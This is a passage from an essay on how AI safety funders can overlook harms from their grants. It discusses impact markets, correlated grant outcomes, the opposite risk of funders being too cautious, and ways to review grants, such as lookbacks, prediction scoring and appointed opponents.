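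Sempere showed his individual assessments to some of the fund's managers but published only two as examples. He worried that public assessments would hurt people who had taken a reasonable risk, especially if he had misjudged them. The concern applies even more to a review of harmful grants, because most researchers would much rather hear that their project failed than that it made the world more dangerous.

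### Paid for success and never charged for harm

Hidden harms become more of a problem when somebody profits from the visible benefits. Ofer Givoli and Owen Cotton-Barratt made this argument in 2022 about "impact markets", which were meant to bring investors into charity. In such a market, a team sells investors certificates in its project and spends the money on the work. If the project turns out well, a charitable funder buys the certificates for more than the investors paid. The investors have to predict which projects will succeed, while the funder only has to recognize success afterwards.

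In *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects*, Givoli and Cotton-Barratt point out that an impact certificate can't be worth less than nothing, so investors lose the same amount whether a project causes a catastrophe or fails harmlessly.

A project with a 60% chance of doing 10 units of good and a 40% chance of doing 30 units of harm has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 30 = −6. But a backer who receives 10 for success and pays nothing for harm expects 0.6 × 10 = +6. If the project costs less than 6 to carry out, the backer will make money on average, even if everyone involved knows that the project is expected to do more harm than good.

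Careful funders can't easily correct this, because the price of a certificate depends on whichever future funder will pay the most. Hindsight makes the problem worse, because a reckless project that happens to succeed will look more sensible afterwards than it was.

Denis Drescher, who was building an impact market, had proposed that funders pay no more for a project than it had seemed worth beforehand. Under that rule, backers of the project in the example would earn nothing. Givoli and Cotton-Barratt doubted that funders would keep to a complicated rule when they could simply buy results they liked.

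In his reply, Drescher argued that prize contests already reward people for results and don't routinely cause catastrophes. His team could also delete certificates or shut down the website. Others compared the market to ordinary companies, whose shareholders can lose their investment but don't have to pay for all the damage the company does. One answer was that a harmful company usually stops growing or gets sued by its victims, whereas a single act by an AI or biology project might do lasting damage before anyone could respond.

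A commenter suggested requiring backers to put down a deposit that they would lose if the project did harm. In the example, a deposit of 15 reduces the backer's expected gain to 6 − 0.4 × 15 = 0, so a larger one would remove any reason to invest. The deposit can be smaller than the harm because the backer has a 40% chance of losing it. For a project with a 99% chance of earning 10 and a 1% chance of disaster, the deposit would have to be 990 to have the same effect, which few people with a promising idea could afford. Another suggestion was to make insurance compulsory, since insurers would charge more for dangerous projects. Both schemes work only if someone can recognize the harm when it happens.

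In practice, few people wanted to invest. *Impact Market Mini-Grants Results* describes a trial with 18 forecasting projects and at least $20,000 in promised rewards. Some projects collapsed, and their investors lost everything they had put in. *Manifund Q1 Retro*, written after three more programmes, reports that investors were hard to attract and that certificates had not led to better funding decisions in any of them. The person who wrote *What happened to impact markets?* later offered a session on the subject, and nobody signed up.

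### Ordinary grantees and grantmakers

The argument applies only weakly to most grantees. A researcher on a grant usually gets the same salary whether the project succeeds, fails or does harm. Most grantees also care about AI safety, or they would take better-paid work elsewhere.

A researcher's next grant depends on results that a funder can see. If AI companies adopt their method, the researcher can list this as a success without knowing what the companies did with it. A researcher who leaves a promising method unpublished because it might speed up AI has less to show for the year's work.

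Funders seldom try to get their money back. In the discussion of the video game, a Long-Term Future Fund manager said they were nervous about reclaiming a grant for poor progress unless both sides had agreed beforehand what satisfactory progress meant. The manager was more willing to reclaim money that had been spent on something other than the project. A grantee who did harm by carrying out the plan would keep the money, which seems fair because the fund had approved the plan.

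Grantmakers gain more from successes than they lose from failures. Other people in the field admire a grantmaker who was first to support an organization that later became important, and supporting one that failed does little damage to the grantmaker's reputation. EA Funds promises that its Transformative AI Fund will be "tolerant of failure". That is sensible for projects that achieve nothing, but it can make a grantmaker too relaxed about projects that might do harm.

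Unlike investors in an impact market, grantmakers can suffer when their grants cause some kinds of harm. They can lose donors or their jobs over a scandal. They also decide before the work begins, so in the example they can take the possible 30 units of harm into account and refuse the project. Their incentives are lopsided mainly for harms that nobody will trace back to them, which usually include faster AI capabilities.

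### Why many grants do not average out

A funder might accept that it can't see every harm and still expect the good grants to outnumber the bad. Zhang used this argument to explain why he thought grantmaking was worthwhile even if he was unsure about any single action. He compared each grant to a toss of a coin that is slightly more likely to land on the good side. With enough tosses, the total is very likely to be positive.

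Suppose each grant has a 60% chance of being worth +1 and a 40% chance of being worth −1. The average grant is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2, so 100 grants are worth +20 on average. If the results are independent, the standard deviation of the total (its typical distance from the average) is about 9.8. Zero is about two standard deviations below the average, so the total has about a 98% chance of being positive.

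But grants often depend on the same belief. A funder who thinks that safety researchers make AI companies more careful might pay for a training course, a fellowship and a conference, all of which send people to those companies. If the belief is wrong, all three grants may do harm. In a similar example from Zhang, programmes that bring people into the field can do good in several ways, but a few shared mistakes could make nearly all of them help capabilities more than safety.

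If the grants' results correlate at 0.3, the standard deviation of the total for 100 grants rises from 9.8 to about 54. The average total is still +20, but the chance of a positive total falls to about 64%. These figures are rough because they assume the totals follow a bell curve.

| Number of grants | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 98% | 73% | 64% |
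| 1,000 | almost 100% | 74% | 65% |

When a funder's grants are correlated, making ten times as many hardly helps. The funder would gain more by supporting some projects that would still be useful if its main belief were wrong. For example, it could pay for government testing of AI models as well as safety researchers at AI companies.

Zhang saw two other weaknesses in his coin-tossing argument. A funder may not get many tosses before advanced AI arrives, and one terrible grant could cancel the good done by all the others. His impression was that the correlation between grants is high, though not very close to 1, and that one or a few grants are reasonably likely to dominate the total impact.

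Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the *AI 2027* project, and Alexandra Oprea developed the point about terrible grants in their paper on counterproductive altruism. Many donors believe that the best projects do hundreds or thousands of times as much good as ordinary ones. Kokotajlo and Oprea argued that the reasons for expecting such enormous successes also apply to failures. A project's effect often depends on several factors multiplied together, such as how many people it reaches, how much it changes what they do and how long the change lasts. If the change is for the worse, multiplying the same factors produces an enormous harm. They also argued that when an ambitious project displaces a better one, the loss can be as large as the success would have been.

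Kokotajlo and Oprea concluded that a type of project can be net-negative even if almost every example is good. For example, a grant with a 99% chance of being worth +1 and a 1% chance of being worth −150 has an expected value of 0.99 − 1.5 = −0.51. Yet a funder who makes 100 independent grants of this kind has a 37% chance (0.99^100) of never seeing a disaster, in which case its record would seem to justify making more.

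AI safety funding may still be net-positive even if some grants do enormous harm, because rare successes may do even more good. Light screening makes sense if the successes outweigh the harms, which was the assumption behind the Manifund reply described earlier. But a funder can't tell from its ordinary grants whether they do, because the largest successes and harms may not have happened yet.

### When funders are too cautious

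Funders can also make the opposite mistake. When Zvi Mowshowitz helped to divide the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money in 2021, he noticed that his fellow recommenders were very reluctant to support a project with an obvious possible harm. They were more relaxed about cheap projects that might not achieve much but seemed unlikely to hurt anyone. Mowshowitz thought that important work nearly always carries some risk of harm. Funders who screen only for whether a project could backfire will therefore tend to let through projects too small to matter.

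Suppose a safe project is worth +1, and a riskier one has a 90% chance of being worth +10 and a 10% chance of being worth −30. The riskier project has an expected value of 9 − 3 = +6, six times that of the safe one, but a nervous committee will refuse it. If the committee refuses 20 such projects, it gives up 120 units of expected value, though it can truthfully say that it has probably prevented about two harmful projects.

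When a funder rejects a project, nobody sees the benefits it would have had. The applicant takes another job, and the research either doesn't get done or comes out years later from someone else. A grantmaker will have to explain to colleagues why they approved a project that later causes a scandal, but can forget about rejecting one that would have succeeded.

Insisting on safe projects can mean giving up a great deal of expected good. Zhang thought that reliably doing good might be somewhat easier for people who gave up more than 99.9% of their expected positive impact, but still pretty hard. A funder that refused every project with a realistic chance of harm would have very little left to support in AI safety.

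These two biases can exist in the same organization because they concern different harms. Funders are likely to be too cautious about scandals, lawsuits and bad conduct, which are easy to notice and blame on someone, and too bold about acceleration, which is hard to notice or blame on anyone. The same grantmaker may refuse an outspoken campaigner but approve a respectable laboratory whose research is much more useful to AI companies.

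The balance probably differs between funders. A large foundation with several layers of approval and a donor who cares about his public image is more likely to turn down good but controversial projects. It can still be careless about speeding up AI capabilities when the applicant is respectable, as Open Philanthropy's published case for its OpenAI grant suggests. The Long-Term Future Fund faced some of the same pressure from the charity that housed it. Zhang said legal or public-relations concerns had blocked a small number of grants he liked, and that a manager tried to find another funder for the most promising ones.

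Funds that let a single supporter approve a grant are more likely to be too bold, because of the unilateralist's curse. New funds that expect a lot of money soon are also more likely to be too bold, since their staff will feel pressure to spend it. Individual donors vary most. The reader who held back $300,000 to $400,000 in 2023 was worried about speeding up AI capabilities, the harm that professional funders are most likely to overlook. Zhang told him that a donor with good judgement might well avoid this harm better than the fund did, if capabilities were the donor's main concern and he or she could find good projects directly. These are inferences from funders' incentives, since nobody has counted how often each kind of funder makes each mistake.

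### Reviewing past grants

The best example of a funder checking its own work is GiveWell, which recommends global health charities to donors. It reviews some of its grants two or three years after making them and publishes the results. *What We've Learned from Our First Lookbacks* gives two reasons for these reviews, accountability and learning. Less than two weeks after publishing the reviews, GiveWell found an error in its estimates and had to correct them.

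One review concerned dispensers that let people add chlorine to their drinking water. The charity that ran them tracked how many people used them, but a separate study in Kenya suggested that its figures were much too high. GiveWell and the charity then commissioned independent surveys in Uganda and Malawi. Only about a third as many people were using the dispensers as GiveWell had estimated, and GiveWell decided not to renew the funding.

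This review succeeded because GiveWell had a source of information other than the grantee and something simple to measure, since a surveyor can test water for chlorine. GiveWell also found a smaller benefit than expected, not a harm. An AI safety funder would have a harder task in all three respects.

A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund said that the fund had commissioned reviews of past grants but was unhappy with the results. Another manager had planned to look closely at old grants whenever the same people applied again. That would have been a good use of limited time for most purposes, but it would have missed anyone who had used a grant to get a job building more powerful AI, because such a person has no need to reapply.

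Cost is a common objection to evaluating grants. In the discussion of the video game, one person thought a fund could reasonably spend 2% to 8% of its budget on evaluation, though donors might not like it. Another proposed 2%, and estimated that $60,000 would pay a very competent person to review about three years of grants in four to six months. The Long-Term Future Fund had about $3.7 million left when it announced its closure, and 2% of that, about $74,000, would have been enough to try such a review.

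A reviewer looking for acceleration would do better to start with what AI companies publish about their newest models than with grantees' reports. The reviewer could pick out the methods that made the most difference and check whether safety donors had paid for any of them. The reviewer could also follow up with rejected applicants who got money from someone else. If their projects mostly went well, the funder has been too cautious. Companies now publish less about their methods, so the reviewer would also need to interview some of their former staff.

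Other organizations evaluate whole funds. Giving What We Can, a charity that advises donors, examined the Long-Term Future Fund in 2023 and decided to rely on it, according to the charity's *Effective Altruism Funds*. The same year, Zhang said the fund had not tracked its harms well. In 2026 Giving What We Can approached eight funders or advisers that work on catastrophic risks and found only one, a fund for nuclear weapons policy, available and ready for evaluation. The Transformative AI Fund has agreed to an evaluation in early 2027, according to Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*. The evaluators will ask whether it is among the most cost-effective places to give. To answer properly, they will have to subtract any harm its grants have done, which the fund may not have recorded.

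### Forecasts, opponents and outside critics

A funder can also write down what it expects before it makes a grant. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) describes how Open Philanthropy's staff did this. A grantmaker might write, for example, that a grantee had a 70% chance of reaching a milestone within a year. Staff later checked the outcomes, and the organization showed each grantmaker how accurate their predictions had been.

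Prieto drew on 2,850 predictions and found that grantmakers were modestly accurate overall but overconfident about outcomes they considered about 90% likely or more. A reader suggested that some grantmakers might have inflated these high probabilities to help win their colleagues' support for a grant. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that the person who made a prediction usually scored it too, and that the scored predictions might not be typical of the rest.

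Milestone forecasts show whether a grantmaker can predict success, but not whether the success did any good. A 2026 evaluation of 18 AI safety proposals by FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasting, had a similar limitation. Its software compared the chance of a chosen outcome with and without a donation, which is a sensible way to estimate what a grant would change. But all the chosen outcomes were forms of success, such as a government document citing the group's research. The company warned that its software would give too little weight to warning signs that barely affected the chosen outcome.

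Funders could easily add forecasts about harm. A grantmaker could estimate the chance that a leading AI company will say it used the grantee's method to improve performance within three years, or that the project's lead researcher will join a capabilities team. Someone other than the grantmaker should check the answers. These forecasts would miss whatever the companies keep secret, but would make the grantmaker think about how the harm might happen.

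The third remedy is to assign one person to argue against each large grant. Open Philanthropy's write-ups usually included reservations, but the investigator who wanted the grant wrote them. No AI safety funder seems to have published the results of having someone else argue against a grant. Stanford's review panel, described earlier, is the closest to a test of this, but it did not measure whether projects later did less harm.

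An official opponent might quickly become a formality, because colleagues can discount the objections of someone who has to object every time. To avoid this, a funder could rotate the job and ask the opponent to estimate how likely each harm is, not just to make the strongest case against the project. The funder could later compare those estimates with what happened. The funder should also have the opponent argue for a few projects it is about to reject, since otherwise the arrangement would only make it more cautious.

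Outside critics have the advantage of not having to work with the grantmakers afterwards. After Sempere's review, one person replied that EA Funds could pay $2,000 for any evaluation of its grants that received enough reader votes, whatever its conclusion, but admitted that people could game the scheme. Readers may vote for an entertaining attack over a careful study, and a critic who hopes for a grant next year has a reason to be gentle.

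An entrant in a 2022 contest for criticism of effective altruism reported that EA Funds had received roughly $50 million and made hundreds of grants without ever publishing an assessment of how they turned out. In the later discussion of the video game, the same person was almost certain that this had not changed, and seems to have learned only then of Sempere's review of 23 grants. The critic had found a real gap at little cost to the fund, but the contest did not require anyone to fill it. A funder that pays for criticism should therefore promise in advance to reply publicly and say which decisions the criticism will change.
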